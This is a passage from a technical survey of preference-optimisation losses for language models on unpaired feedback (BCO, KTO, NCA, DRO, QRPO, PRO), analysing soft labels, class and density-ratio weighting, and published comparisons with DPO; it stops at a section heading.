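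In a language model, normalisation hardly restricts the probabilities of the logged responses, so a small β mainly makes the targets extreme. For a preference pair at β = 0.1, the target of log 2 requires the preferred response to become 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as likely. At β = 0.01 the factor would be 2¹⁰⁰, which is impossible for many short responses. NCA still prevents a collapse in likelihood at these settings, but the theorem about its optimum no longer describes the trained model.

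### Soft labels for a single score

The simplest way to keep the score of a single response is to use it as a soft label, a target between 0 and 1. Rescale the score to s, so that on a scale from 1 to 5 a 3 becomes 0.5 and a 4 becomes 0.75. The BCE loss is then

−s log σ(r − δ) − (1 − s) log σ(δ − r)

A 4 has the same effect as a response that received three thumbs-up and one thumbs-down. The minimum is where the predicted probability equals s, so the target margin is log[s/(1 − s)]:

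| Score | Soft label | Push at the start, with δ = 0 | Target margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | +0.50 | no finite target |
| 4 | 0.75 | +0.25 | +1.10 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −1.10 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.50 | no finite target |

A score of 3 has no effect on the first update, but if other examples later move the response's implicit reward away from the reference point, the 3 pulls it back. Discarding middling scores would lose this effect. Weighting a hard label by its score changes how strongly the example pushes the reward but leaves the target infinite. Compressing the labels, for example to a range from 0.05 to 0.95, gives the extreme scores finite targets as well.

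BCE works with any target between 0 and 1, though Wang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *UNA*, wrongly say that such scores rule it out and leave only the squared error. For example, NCA's two loss terms for a response amount to BCE with the soft label w_i/(w_i + 1/K). In the example with α = 1, this label is 0.72 for the response scored 4 and 0.49 for the one scored 3.

Soft labels do not correct for Z(x). A score of 4 gets the same target on an easy prompt as on a hard one, and δ is a single number for all prompts, as in BCO, so a prompt's difficulty still distorts the training signal.

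### Regression on the score

Another option is to train the implicit reward to predict the score. UNA (unified alignment) does this by putting the two on a common scale and minimising the squared difference between them.

At the optimum, the true reward is r(x,y) + β log Z(x), and UNA drops the second term. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is the special case Z(x) = 1, which they note holds exactly when the reward has the form β log(π_θ/π_ref). But nothing ensures that a rater's scores take that form. For example, if scores range from 0 to 1, exp(R/β) is never below 1, so Z(x) equals 1 only at prompts where every response scores 0.

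The choice of scale therefore matters. If the loss compares the implicit reward directly with scores from 0 to 1, every target is zero or higher, and nothing in the training data pushes a response below its starting probability. At β = 0.03, the value used for UNA's score-based runs, a middling response with a score of 0.5 would have to become 17 million times as likely. Passing the implicit reward through σ first would make the target for that response's implicit reward zero, as with soft labels.

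The experiments used HelpSteer2, with a weighted sum of the helpfulness, correctness and coherence ratings as the score. For all four models, the score version did better than UNA's own BCE version on binary labels in IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. It raised the result from 26.5% to 37.3% on Mistral-7B and from 39.6% to 53.5% on Qwen3-8B. It did worse on a set of hard mathematics problems for three of the four models.

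Something other than the scores may explain the gains. The score version used a learning rate six times that of the other methods, though Wang and colleagues searched for good settings for each. All four models were also base models without supervised fine-tuning. If every target was zero or higher, the score version would have trained them partly to imitate the logged answers, which by itself teaches a base model to follow instructions.

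*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) also objects that the implicit reward goes to infinity when the reference model gives a good response almost no probability. This cannot happen at the start of training, when every implicit reward is zero. A more practical problem is that the model can reach the target reward and still almost never write the response. If a good response has a reference log-probability of −200, a target reward of 1 at β = 0.03 raises it only to about −167.

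### Learning the missing term

Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), by Richemond and colleagues, keeps the squared error and puts the missing term back. A second network computes a value V(x) for each prompt, and both networks minimise

½ E[(R(x,y) − V(x) − r(x,y))²]

This loss is zero if and only if the policy is optimal and V(x) = β log Z(x). A loss of zero means r = R − V(x) for every response, so π_θ(y|x) must equal π_ref(y|x) exp(R/β) divided by exp(V(x)/β). These probabilities sum to 1 only when V(x) = β log Z(x). The two networks can therefore train at the same time without any explicit link between them.

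In the earlier example of a decent response to a hard prompt and to an easy one, subtracting this V(x) gives exactly the optimal policy's implicit rewards, which are positive for the hard prompt and negative for the easy one.

At the start of training, when r is zero, the best V(x) is the average score of the logged responses to the prompt. V(x) therefore acts at first like a per-prompt threshold, with larger updates for responses whose scores are further from it. As the policy changes, V(x) moves towards β log Z(x). Because DRO's responses come from a fixed dataset, a wrong V(x) biases the updates, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning subtracting such a value only reduces noise.

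The uniqueness proof requires data on every response that the reference model could write. With one response per prompt, V(x) = R(x,y) and r = 0 also give a loss of zero, even though the policy has learned nothing. DRO therefore depends on the value network being unable to memorise each prompt, so that it learns the typical scores for similar prompts instead. The learned reference points in PIPA and UAPO carry the same risk.

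In 2024, Richemond and colleagues trained T5 models of 770 million and 3 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. PaLM 2, a language model used as the judge, preferred DRO's responses to KTO's 63.4% of the time for the smaller model and 57.5% for the larger. KTO received only labels, based on whether each score was above its minibatch average, while DRO used both numeric scores and a value network, so the result does not separate the benefits of the two. UltraFeedback also has several responses per prompt, so the experiments did not test DRO on truly unpaired data.

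One of their ablations bears on BCO and KTO as well. When the smaller model used a single value for the whole batch, its win rate against the starting model fell from 76.6% to 72.1%. Sharing one network between the policy and the value did much more harm and reduced it to 55.5%. (The algorithm as printed omits β, which the paper calls τ, from the regularisation term of the policy update. This makes no difference at the default of τ = 1 but does at other values.)

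Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), by Matrenok and colleagues, uses the same kind of regression but changes the reward so that Z(x) has a known value. The new reward is the share of the reference model's responses to the prompt that score lower than the given one. For responses from the reference model, this share is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so

Z = ∫₀¹ e^(t/β) dt = β(e^(1/β) − 1)

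at every prompt. The loss is the squared difference between r(x,y) and the new reward minus β log Z. At β = 0.1, β log Z is 0.77, so a response gets a positive target only if it beats 77% of what the reference model writes. The target is 0.13 at the 90th percentile and −0.27 at the median.

QRPO estimates a rank, which is fairly easy, instead of Z(x), which is intractable. But to estimate the rank, a developer must still sample responses from the reference model and score them on the same scale, so a log of user ratings is not enough. Ranking also discards the size of the gaps between scores.

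### DPO as a loss on single responses

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, start from DPO instead and show that part of it already works on single responses. Let m be the difference r₁ − r₂ for two responses to the same prompt, and p the share of people who prefer the first. The expected DPO loss is −p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m). Since log σ(m) − log σ(−m) = m, this equals

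−(p − ½)m − ½[log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

The first term is a difference of two implicit rewards, so averaging over opponents splits it into one term for each response, proportional to −s(y) r(x,y). Here s(y) is the share of comparisons that the response wins, minus ½. The second term does not depend on the preferences. It is smallest at m = 0 and acts as a regulariser that keeps the implicit rewards close together.

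Any signal that rates a single response can replace s(y). A thumbs-up becomes +½, a thumbs-down becomes −½, and a numeric score is used with an average subtracted from it. Guo and colleagues call the resulting method PRO.

The split also shows why DPO lets both responses lose probability. DPO computes the regulariser only on the labelled pair, where it depends on nothing but the difference in rewards. If it covered every possible response, any minimum would fix the level too: unlabelled responses would share one probability ratio, with good responses above it and bad ones below. Covering them all is impossible, so PRO lumps every unlabelled response into one "hyper response" H, whose probability is whatever the labelled responses leave over. Writing c for the strength of the regulariser, the loss for a single response is

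−s r(x,y) − (c/2)[log σ(r(x,y) − r_H) + log σ(r_H − r(x,y))]

where r_H is the implicit reward of H. Since a logged response has a probability of something like 10⁻²⁰, H has a probability of almost exactly 1 under both models, and r_H is practically zero. Guo and colleagues set it to zero in all their reported experiments.

With r_H = 0, the formula can be rearranged into c times BCE with a reference point of zero and the soft label ½ + s/c. At the default c of 2.5, a thumbs-up has a soft label of 0.7 and a target reward of 0.85. For a thumbs-down they are 0.3 and −0.85. At c = 1 the labels are 1 and 0, which gives the unshifted BCE of *ULMA*. PRO for single responses therefore differs from that loss only in having finite targets, and it treats Z(x) the same way.

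The theory also requires the scores at each prompt to average zero. With one response per prompt, that would make every score zero, so the single-response version must drop this condition.

Finite targets can still matter a lot. Guo and colleagues removed 99% of the positive examples from a dialogue dataset and gave the remaining ones extra weight to compensate. At c = 2.5, the trained model's responses won only 5.6% of comparisons with the dataset's preferred responses, and the model produced a lot of repetitive, meaningless text. At c = 17.5, where the soft labels are 0.53 and 0.47, its responses won 57.2%. Multiplying β by 10 or 100 did not solve the problem.

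Their experiments with Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback also give some idea of what the numbers themselves add:

| Training data for PRO | ARC | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary labels, two responses per prompt | 59.8 | 30.1 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Numeric scores, two responses per prompt | 59.5 | 29.3 | 45.9 | 30.8 |
| Numeric scores, four responses per prompt | 59.5 | 29.4 | 49.5 | 32.8 |

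With two responses per prompt, replacing labels with scores improved the result on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, but made the other three results slightly worse. Differences of a point or two are within sampling error, and the binary row shows the best of several values of β, which may favour it. Going from two responses to four helped on TruthfulQA about as much as using scores did. A developer with a limited budget for ratings might therefore gain as much from rating more responses per prompt as from using a finer scale.

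## Weighting the examples

By default, BCO and KTO give every example's loss a weight of 1. A developer can choose other weights before training, usually because one class is larger than the other, the two classes come from different prompts, or some labels are more trustworthy than others. The shape of a loss and NCA's softmax weights also give examples unequal influence, but these are built into the loss.

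For BCE, the effect of any such weight on the minimum follows from the earlier derivation. Write W₊(x,y) for the total weight of the positive examples with prompt x and response y, and W₋(x,y) for the total weight of the negative ones. The minimum is then at

r(x,y) − δ = log[W₊(x,y)/W₋(x,y)]

A weight that depends on the label moves the minimum, but one that depends only on the prompt and the response does not, because it multiplies W₊ and W₋ by the same factor.

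### Unequal numbers of positives and negatives

Suppose a dataset has n_D positive and n_U negative examples, drawn from the same prompts. With class weights λ_D and λ_U, the best margin becomes

r(x,y) − δ = log[p₊(y|x)/p₋(y|x)] + log[λ_D n_D / (λ_U n_U)]

The second term is an offset, the same for every response. For 1,000 positives and 10,000 negatives, with λ_U = 1, it takes these values:

| λ_D | Weighted ratio of positives to negatives | Offset in the margin | Offset in the log-ratio at β = 0.1 |
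|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | −2.30 | −23 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 13.33 | 1.33 | +0.29 | +2.9 |

A response that is equally common in both classes should keep its probability. Without class weights and with δ = 0, the loss instead pushes that probability toward a value e²³ (about 10 billion) times lower.

BCO's running average does not absorb any of the offset. If δ stays at zero, the rewards fall to around −2.30, where the 1,000 positives, each pushing up with a weight of 0.91, balance the 10,000 negatives, each pushing down with a weight of 0.09. But BCO's δ is the average reward, with the classes counted equally, so if every reward falls by 2.30, δ does too. The margins then return to zero, where each example again has a weight of 0.5 and the negatives outweigh the positives ten to one, so the rewards can keep falling. The lag in the moving average slows the fall but does not end it,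 and normalisation hardly limits how far the rewards of the logged responses can fall. A constant δ of +2.30 would absorb the whole offset, but nothing in BCO moves the average to that value.

Jung and colleagues write the BCO loss as an average over the positives plus an average over the negatives, which already gives the classes equal weight. A program that averages over mixed batches instead weights each class by its size. For HelpSteer2, where 38.65% of the responses were positive, Jung and colleagues oversampled the positives for BCO because, they explain, the imbalance could otherwise make training unstable. That fits the drift described above, although the offset here would have been only −0.46.

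For KTO on the same data, they report setting λ_U, the weight on negatives, to 1.58. Negatives were already the larger class, so this lowers the weighted ratio of positives to negatives from 0.63 to 0.40, whereas balancing the classes would raise it to 1. λ_U may be a misprint for λ_D. If they ran it as printed, the KTO baseline in their HelpSteer2 comparison upweighted the wrong class.

### KTO's rule for class weights

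In KTO, class weights move the threshold that determines whether a response's reward rises or falls. They do not add an offset to a target reward, because KTO's loss has no finite target. In the limit, KTO raises a response's reward if λ_D n_D p₊(y|x) exceeds λ_U n_U p₋(y|x), and lowers it otherwise. With 1,000 positives, 10,000 negatives and equal weights, a response's reward would rise only if the response were more than ten times as frequent among the positives as among the negatives.

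Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that

1 ≤ λ_D n_D / (λ_U n_U) ≤ 3/2

With one positive for every ten negatives, this means λ_U = 1 and λ_D between 10 and 15. The interval comes from experiments. On imbalanced samples from the comparison datasets SHP, HH and OpenAssistant, a ratio of 4/3 worked best whichever class was smaller, while on UltraFeedback a ratio of 1 worked best. They suppose the ratio should favour positives because most benchmarks reward producing good outputs more than avoiding bad ones. They suggest that a ratio below 1 may work better for tasks such as preventing toxic output, but they report no experiment on this.

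Their ablation on UltraFeedback varied λ_D with λ_U fixed at 1. Each comparison supplied one positive and one negative example, so λ_D equals the weighted ratio of positives to negatives. MMLU tests general knowledge and HumanEval tests programming.

| λ_D | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 57.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 | 46.3 |
| 0.50 | 57.4 | 47.0 | 32.2 | 30.5 |
| 0.75 | 58.3 | 52.0 | 30.3 | 50.6 |
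| 1.00 | 58.6 | 53.5 | 30.9 | 52.6 |
| 1.33 | 58.5 | 52.0 | 32.8 | 45.4 |
| 2.00 | 58.1 | 43.0 | 32.1 | 45.3 |

On this dataset, the results support a ratio of 1 much better than the other ratios in the interval. A ratio of 1.33, well inside the interval, drops the BBH score below the starting model's, while 0.75, outside it, lowers the score by only 2 points. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the differences in that column reflect only a handful of problems and probably mean little. Large changes in either direction clearly hurt performance. Halving the weight on positives lowered the BBH score by 22 points, and doubling it lowered the GSM8K score by about 10.

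The variant of KTO without a reference model was more sensitive to the class weights. It did best at λ_D = 1.75, and moving to 1.5 or 2.0 lowered GSM8K and BBH scores by several points. A developer who changes the loss should therefore retune the class weights.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also propose, as future work, making λ_D larger while a positive example's margin is negative. This would partly offset KTO's sigmoid, which shrinks the gradient on badly misclassified positives. At a margin of −4, λ_D would have to be about 14 times as large to restore the gradient to its starting size.

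### Discarding 90% of the positives

The best-known evidence that KTO tolerates imbalance comes from an experiment on Llama-7B. Ethayarajh and colleagues randomly discarded up to 90% of the positive examples, which left one positive for every ten negatives. They set λ_D to 13.33 and λ_U to 1, so the weighted ratio of positives to negatives was 4/3. With GPT-4 as the judge, the resulting model still did better than one trained with DPO on the full set of pairs.

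DPO was a weak baseline at this size. In the same paper's comparison of methods, models of up to 7 billion parameters gained almost nothing from alignment beyond what supervised fine-tuning had given them. The imbalance was also benign, because Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded positives at random. The remaining positives had the same mix of prompts as before, and each was still a response that someone had preferred. In a chat log, positives may be scarce because the assistant does badly on certain prompts, in which case the shortage is concentrated on those prompts.

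Weights cannot replace missing examples either. When only 1% of the positive examples were left, PRO failed at its default setting despite the extra weight on those examples.

Heavy weights also make the updates noisier. With one positive to ten negatives, a random batch of 32 contains about three positives, and about 5% of batches contain none. In a batch of 8, the smallest size that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend, the chance of having no positives is 47%. Nearly half the updates would only lower probabilities, and the others would depend heavily on one or two positives, each with 13 times the weight of a negative. Drawing a fixed number of positives for every batch avoids this, but the class weights then have to reflect the proportions in the batch.

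### Different prompts behind the two classes

Class weights treat all positives alike, so they cannot help when the two classes come from different prompts, as with the assistant that writes well and codes badly. Let p₊(x) be the share of positive examples with prompt x, and p₋(x) the same share for the negatives. With classes of equal size, the best BCE margin is

r(x,y) − δ = log[p₊(y|x)/p₋(y|x)] + log[p₊(x)/p₋(x)]

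The second term depends only on the prompt. Suppose that 80% of the positives are about writing and 20% about coding, and that the negatives have the opposite mix. The term is then log 4, or 1.39, for writing and −1.39 for coding. At β = 0.1, this corresponds to a factor of 4¹⁰, about a million. This term alone therefore makes every logged writing response about a million times more likely under the target, and every logged coding response about a million times less likely, regardless of quality.

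The 2024 version of the BCO paper removes this term by multiplying the loss of each negative example by a density-ratio weight:

w(x) = p₊(x)/p₋(x)

The weight changes W₋(x,y) to what it would be if the negatives had the same mix of prompts as the positives, so the prompt term cancels. In the example, negatives about writing get a weight of 4 and negatives about coding get 0.25. Of 100 negatives, the 20 about writing count as 80 and the 80 about coding count as 20.

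The correction makes averages over the examples noisier. A common measure of this effect is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², the number of equally weighted examples that would give an average with about the same noise. For the 100 weighted negatives here, it is 100²/(20 × 16 + 80 × 0.0625), or about 31. If the split were 99 to 1 instead of 80 to 20, it would be about one. Capping the weights limits the added noise but leaves part of the unwanted term in place.

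### Estimating the density ratio

Nobody knows p₊(x) and p₋(x), but another classifier can estimate their ratio. Jung and colleagues trained one on embeddings of the prompts (lists of numbers that represent their content) to predict whether a prompt came from the positive or the negative class. If g(x) is the predicted probability of the positive class, then

g(x)/(1 − g(x)) ≈ n_D p₊(x) / [n_U p₋(x)]

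The derivation assumes classes of equal size, so the weight equals these odds. With unequal classes, the odds also contain the factor n_D/n_U. They can still be used unchanged, and they then correct both the class imbalance and the prompt mismatch. But a developer with 1,000 positives and 10,000 negatives who also sets λ_D to 10 would correct the imbalance twice, moving the offset from 0 to +2.30.

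The classifier must not memorise individual prompts. In a log where each prompt appears once, a classifier that did so would identify every negative perfectly and give it a weight of zero, leaving only positives to train on. The estimate is useful only if the classifier learns broad features, such as the topic, that prompts in both classes share. How broad they should be is a matter of judgement. A classifier that separates only writing from coding leaves differences in difficulty among the coding prompts uncorrected.

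In 2024, Jung and colleagues tested the weight on labels from UltraFeedback, including the mismatched single-model data described earlier. For one dataset, the win rates in the paper's text differ from those in its table, so the size of any improvement there is uncertain.

The BCO loss in the 2025 version omits the weight, which would have had less effect in that version's experiments. When a developer splits pairs into positives and negatives, both classes have the same prompts and the ratio is 1 everywhere. Most prompts in the HelpSteer2 conversion also had one response in each class. The 2025 results are therefore weak evidence of how BCO behaves on a log where the prompts differ strongly between the two classes.

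### Which mix of prompts to aim for

In the 80/20 example, weighting only the negatives leaves coding with 20% of the weight in both classes, which a developer may not want because coding is where users complained. Weighting both classes to an even mix avoids this by giving coding half the total weight. The larger topic in each class gets a weight of 0.625 and the smaller one gets 2.5. The prompt term still cancels, and the effective sample size is 64% of each class.

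Another way to cancel the prompt term is to leave the weights alone and add the log-odds of the prompt classifier, log[g(x)/(1 − g(x))], to the margin. The best value of r(x,y) − δ is then log[p₊(y|x)/p₋(y|x)], which has no prompt term. PIPA's learned reference point is the same correction in different notation. In the example, a positive about writing starts with a margin of 1.39 and so an upward weight of 0.2, while a negative about writing starts with a downward weight of 0.8. The 80 positives and the 20 negatives therefore contribute 16 each in total, and coding balances in the same way. These starting weights have the same proportions as those for the even mix.

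All three corrections discard the information that the assistant is worse at coding. This is usually desirable, because making logged code less likely overall does not teach a model to program. But if the assistant should refuse a whole category of prompts, and every answer it has given there is bad, correcting the mismatch leaves almost nothing to learn from.

### Confidence in individual labels

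A score of 5 is probably a more reliable thumbs-up than a score of 4. Ethayarajh and colleagues did not test their suggestion of giving extreme scores more weight. One simple version uses the distance from the threshold:

w = |score − threshold|

With a threshold of 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, scores of 1 and 5 get a weight of 2, scores of 2 and 4 get a weight of 1, and a score of 3 gets a weight of 0. At the start of training, these weights push the rewards in the same proportions as soft labels do. If the same response appears with different ratings, the weights of its positive and negative labels are summed separately. Two ratings of 4 and one of 1 give W₊ = 2 and W₋ = 2, so the target margin is zero, even though two of the three labels are positive.

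Distance weights also change the balance between the classes. Suppose 100 ratings consist of 40 fives, 20 fours, 15 threes, 10 twos and 15 ones, with a threshold of 3.5. There are 60 positives and 40 negatives, a ratio of 1.5, but their total weights are 70 and 60, a ratio of 1.17. Anyone who applies KTO's rule to weighted data should use the ratio of total weights.

*Reward Difference Optimization For Sample Reweighting In Offline RLHF* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports the nearest test on pairs. It multiplied the DPO loss of each pair by R^α, where R is the difference between a reward model's scores for the two responses and α lies between 0 and 1. The trained models were then scored on the HH dialogue data by a second reward model that had not supplied the weights. The average score rose from −1.068 for the starting Alpaca-7B model to −1.010 with DPO. Weighted DPO nearly doubled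 that small gain, reaching −0.961 with α = 0.5 and −0.962 with α = 1.

The evidence applies only loosely to single ratings. R compares two responses to the same prompt, so the effect of prompt difficulty partly cancels, whereas it fully affects the distance between a single score and a global threshold. An extreme score may also come from a rater who rarely uses the middle of the scale. Giving extreme scores more weight would then favour those raters rather than reliable labels.

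### Weights for users who rarely click

A more recent test with unpaired data takes its confidence weights from the user. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ToolRec*, trained a model to suggest follow-up queries in Xiaobu, the phone maker OPPO's assistant, which has over 150 million monthly users. The model writes a set of suggestions, and the set counts as positive if the user clicks any of them. They trained with KTO, weighting each example by

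- 1 − α tanh((u − μ)/s) for a positive
- 1 + α tanh((u − μ)/s) for a negative

Here u is the user's overall click rate, α limits how far the weights can move from 1, s sets the scale, and μ is 0.07, the upper quartile of click rates. With α = 0.5, a user whose click rate is s above μ gets a weight of 0.62 on clicks and 1.38 on non-clicks. (The paper calls s the standard error of the click rates. It presumably means the standard deviation, since with millions of users a standard error would be so small that nearly every weight would sit at one of its limits.)

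The reasoning is that someone who rarely clicks will ignore good suggestions too, so their non-clicks carry little information and their rare clicks carry a lot. Luo and colleagues chose the formula empirically, but it resembles a density-ratio weight with users in place of prompts. The ratio of a user's share of the positives to their share of the negatives is proportional to u/(1 − u), so the exact weight on non-clicks would also rise with the click rate, from 0.036 at u = 0.035 to 0.163 at u = 0.14, a factor of 4.5. The tanh keeps the range narrower, and with α = 0.5 no non-click can count more than three times as much as another. The same idea could correct for lenient raters in thumbs-up data, where there are no numeric scores to adjust.

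In online A/B tests, Luo and colleagues report significantly higher click-through rates and more total clicks than with strong baselines. The tests evaluate the whole system, which also retrieves relevant phone functions for the prompt and gives extra weight to clicks on suggestions that trigger those functions. The results show that weighted KTO can work on real click logs at scale, but they don't isolate the effect of the user weights.

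### Responses that the current model would not write

The responses in a log come from an older model, and as training proceeds the current model may write something quite different. Reinforcement learning calls such data off-policy. The standard correction weights each response by how much more likely the current model is to write it than the model that wrote it. If the reference model wrote the log, this weight is

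π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) = exp(r(x,y)/β)

which is a function of the implicit reward. In the earlier worked example, with rewards of 0.3 and −0.1 at β = 0.1, the weights are 20 and 0.37. They soon become unusable for whole responses. If the log-ratio varies between responses with a standard deviation of 3 and a normal distribution, the effective sample size is e⁻⁹ of the data, or about one example in 8,000.

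*WPO* (2024) proposes a milder weight for DPO, the length-normalised probability of a response under the current model. If the two responses in the worked example have 100 tokens each, their log-probabilities of −42 and −50 give weights of e^−0.42 and e^−0.50, or 0.66 and 0.61. A very improbable response, with an average log-probability of −2 per token, gets a weight of 0.14.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that this is not a true off-policy correction, because the weight leaves out the probability under the model that wrote the response. Before length normalisation, the weight would be correct only if that model gave every response the same probability. It still improved DPO consistently in that paper's experiments, so its benefit probably does not depend on the theory behind it.

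Such weights depend on the prompt and the response but not on the label, so they leave the BCE minimum unchanged for a classifier on single responses, which weakens the case for using them. They do affect which examples a network of limited capacity fits best, and a developer may well prefer that these resemble the text the model now produces. The weights can also upset the class balance by accident. After supervised fine-tuning on the positives, the model will tend to find them more probable than the negatives and so give them larger weights. If the average weights are 0.66 for positives and 0.50 for negatives, a balanced dataset would have a weighted ratio of positives to negatives of 1.32, the setting at which KTO lost 7 points on BBH.

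## How the results compare with DPO

DPO can train only on pairs, so nearly all published comparisons with BCO, KTO or NCA on equal data start from pairs and split them into single examples for the other methods. These comparisons show what a developer who already has pairs gains or loses by giving up the pairing, but they are weaker evidence about how well the methods work on logs that never contained pairs.

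### KTO from 1 to 30 billion parameters

In 2024, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Pythia models of 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and Llama models of 7, 13 and 30 billion on a mixture of three comparison datasets. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the responses that supervised fine-tuning would have used as targets. When both methods were applied after supervised fine-tuning, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size, even though it was trained without the information about which responses were paired.

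When both methods skipped supervised fine-tuning, KTO did better than DPO on all three Llama models, and the difference was significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. The Pythia models showed no significant difference. Without supervised fine-tuning, DPO made responses much longer, and the models rambled and invented further turns of the conversation. KTO kept the length about the same. This helps a developer who wants to skip a training stage, but it doesn't show that KTO learns more from the feedback, because DPO's usual recipe includes supervised fine-tuning.

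The same paper also tests more simply whether pairs matter, by training the models with a version of PPO that used the fixed dataset and gave every preferred response a reward of +1 and every rejected one −1. This method matched DPO on every model except Llama-30B, although it was sensitive to its settings. So on most of these models, pairing gave DPO little advantage over crude binary rewards. But the smaller models gained almost nothing from any alignment method, so most differences between methods would not have shown up on them.

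### A 13.5-point gap on school mathematics

KTO's best-known result comes from one epoch of training on UltraFeedback, starting from Zephyr-β-SFT. KTO trained either on both responses from each pair or on only one of them:

| Training | GSM8K | BBH | TydiQA | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.0 | 46.3 | 36.3 | 6.4 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 7.8 |
| KTO, both responses | 53.5 | 52.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
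| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 37.7 | 11.6 |

The rounding of the scores suggests that the GSM8K test had 200 problems. If so, the KTO model solved 27 more than the DPO model. That difference is nearly three times the sampling error, so it is probably not due to chance. On MMLU and HumanEval, the two models scored within a point of each other.

The last row controls for the number of updates. All runs used a batch size of 32, so splitting each pair into two examples gave KTO twice as many updates as DPO. With one response per prompt, KTO had the same number of updates as DPO and used half as much text, but it kept 10 points of its lead on GSM8K.

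DPO barely changed the starting model, which suggests that one epoch at these settings was too little training. The shared learning rate probably hurt KTO's performance too, since Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO works best at two to ten times DPO's rate. KTO did much better at these settings, but the result doesn't show how the two methods would compare if each were tuned.

### One response per prompt, and human judges

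Ethayarajh and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO's answers beat the dataset's own in 60.0% of comparisons, and KTO's did in 65.2%. KTO still won 63.1% when trained on only one response per prompt, so using 72% less data evidently did little harm. The 90% intervals are about 3.7 points either way, so this version's 3.1-point lead over DPO could be due to chance.

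Human raters saw a larger difference. They compared 214 answers from each model with the dataset's answers and preferred KTO's 72.9% of the time and DPO's 62.1%, a significant gap. Their individual judgements of KTO's answers agreed with GPT-4's 68.7% of the time, compared with about 57% expected by chance given how often the raters and GPT-4 each preferred those answers. GPT-4's verdicts were therefore only a rough guide to human preferences in this experiment, and most later comparisons rely on similar judges.

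The KTO paper suggests a theoretical reason for the larger gap with human judges. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt leaves DPO's predicted choices unchanged, but it changes the values that KTO assigns if the reference point stays fixed. However, KTO's exact reference point is an average of rewards, so it would rise by the same constant and leave every value unchanged. The paper's theorem therefore depends on a fixed reference point, which KTO's definition does not support.

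### NCA and the value of extra responses

Chen and colleagues used the same starting model and dataset in 2024 but kept all four scored responses to each prompt. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10. Human raters determined the wins against DPO.

| Training | Responses per prompt | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | Wins against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 6.45 | 85.2% | – |
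| KTO | 2 | 7.12 | 91.9% | – |
| DPO, one pair | 2 | 7.34 | 90.6% | 50.0% |
| DPO, best response paired with each of the others | 4 | 7.22 | 91.6% | 58.1% |
| DPO, all six pairs | 4 | 7.38 | 90.3% | 48.1% |
| InfoNCA | 4 | 7.63 | 92.4% | 56.9% |
| NCA | 4 | 7.52 | 90.3% | 59.4% |

NCA beat ordinary DPO 59.4% of the time, but DPO with three pairs per prompt did so 58.1% of the time. All the win rates correspond to whole numbers out of 160, which would fit two judgements for each of the 80 conversations. If so, NCA and three-pair DPO differ by two judgements, and each rate has a sampling error of about 4 points. NCA's lead is clearer in GPT-4's grades, at 7.52 against 7.22.

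Another experiment in the paper varied the number of responses per prompt. With only two, NCA scored 7.32 on MT-Bench and InfoNCA 7.38, about the same as DPO's 7.34. Nearly all of their advantage over DPO therefore came from the third and fourth responses, and the numeric scores alone made no visible difference. A developer who has four rated responses per prompt is better off using them all, but training DPO on three pairs may capture much of the benefit.

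KTO scored lower than DPO on MT-Bench and higher on AlpacaEval. Chen and colleagues tuned β for KTO and used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, as KTO's inventors recommend. KTO did not repeat the large lead over DPO reported in its original paper, but this experiment used different benchmarks and trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

### NCA on mathematics and code

NCA had a much bigger lead on reasoning tasks. Chen and colleagues trained two models with DPO and NCA on UltraInteract, a dataset of paired solutions to reasoning problems, and on pairs from UltraFeedback. Both methods used the same β. The table shows four of the eight benchmarks and the average of all eight.

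| Model and training | GSM-Plus | SVAMP | MATH | HumanEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, starting model | 28.5 | 26.9 | 5.8 | 28.1 | 24.5 |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 12.1 | 34.1 | 6.4 | 31.7 | 25.5 |
| Mistral-7B, NCA | 32.3 | 65.3 | 11.7 | 26.8 | 35.7 |
| Mixtral-8×7B, starting model | 57.6 | 85.9 | 40.1 | 61.0 | 56.3 |
| Mixtral-8×7B, DPO | 55.8 | 67.3 | 35.3 | 47.6 | 50.1 |
| Mixtral-8×7B, NCA | 61.5 | 86.8 | 41.6 | 62.8 | 57.9 |

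On the larger model, NCA raised the average score by 1.6 points and DPO lowered it by 6.2, so DPO's drop accounts for most of the gap. On the smaller model, nearly all of NCA's lead comes from three sets of school math word problems (GSM-Plus, SVAMP and ASDiv), and DPO did better on HumanEval.

This fits Chen and colleagues' explanation. In reasoning data, the preferred response is often the correct solution, so a loss that lets its probability fall can make the model worse at problems it could already solve. They expect DPO to suit chat data, where the preferred response is only the better of two. KTO's gain on GSM8K is consistent with this explanation, since KTO also compares each response with a reference point rather than with its paired response.

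### BCO on paired data

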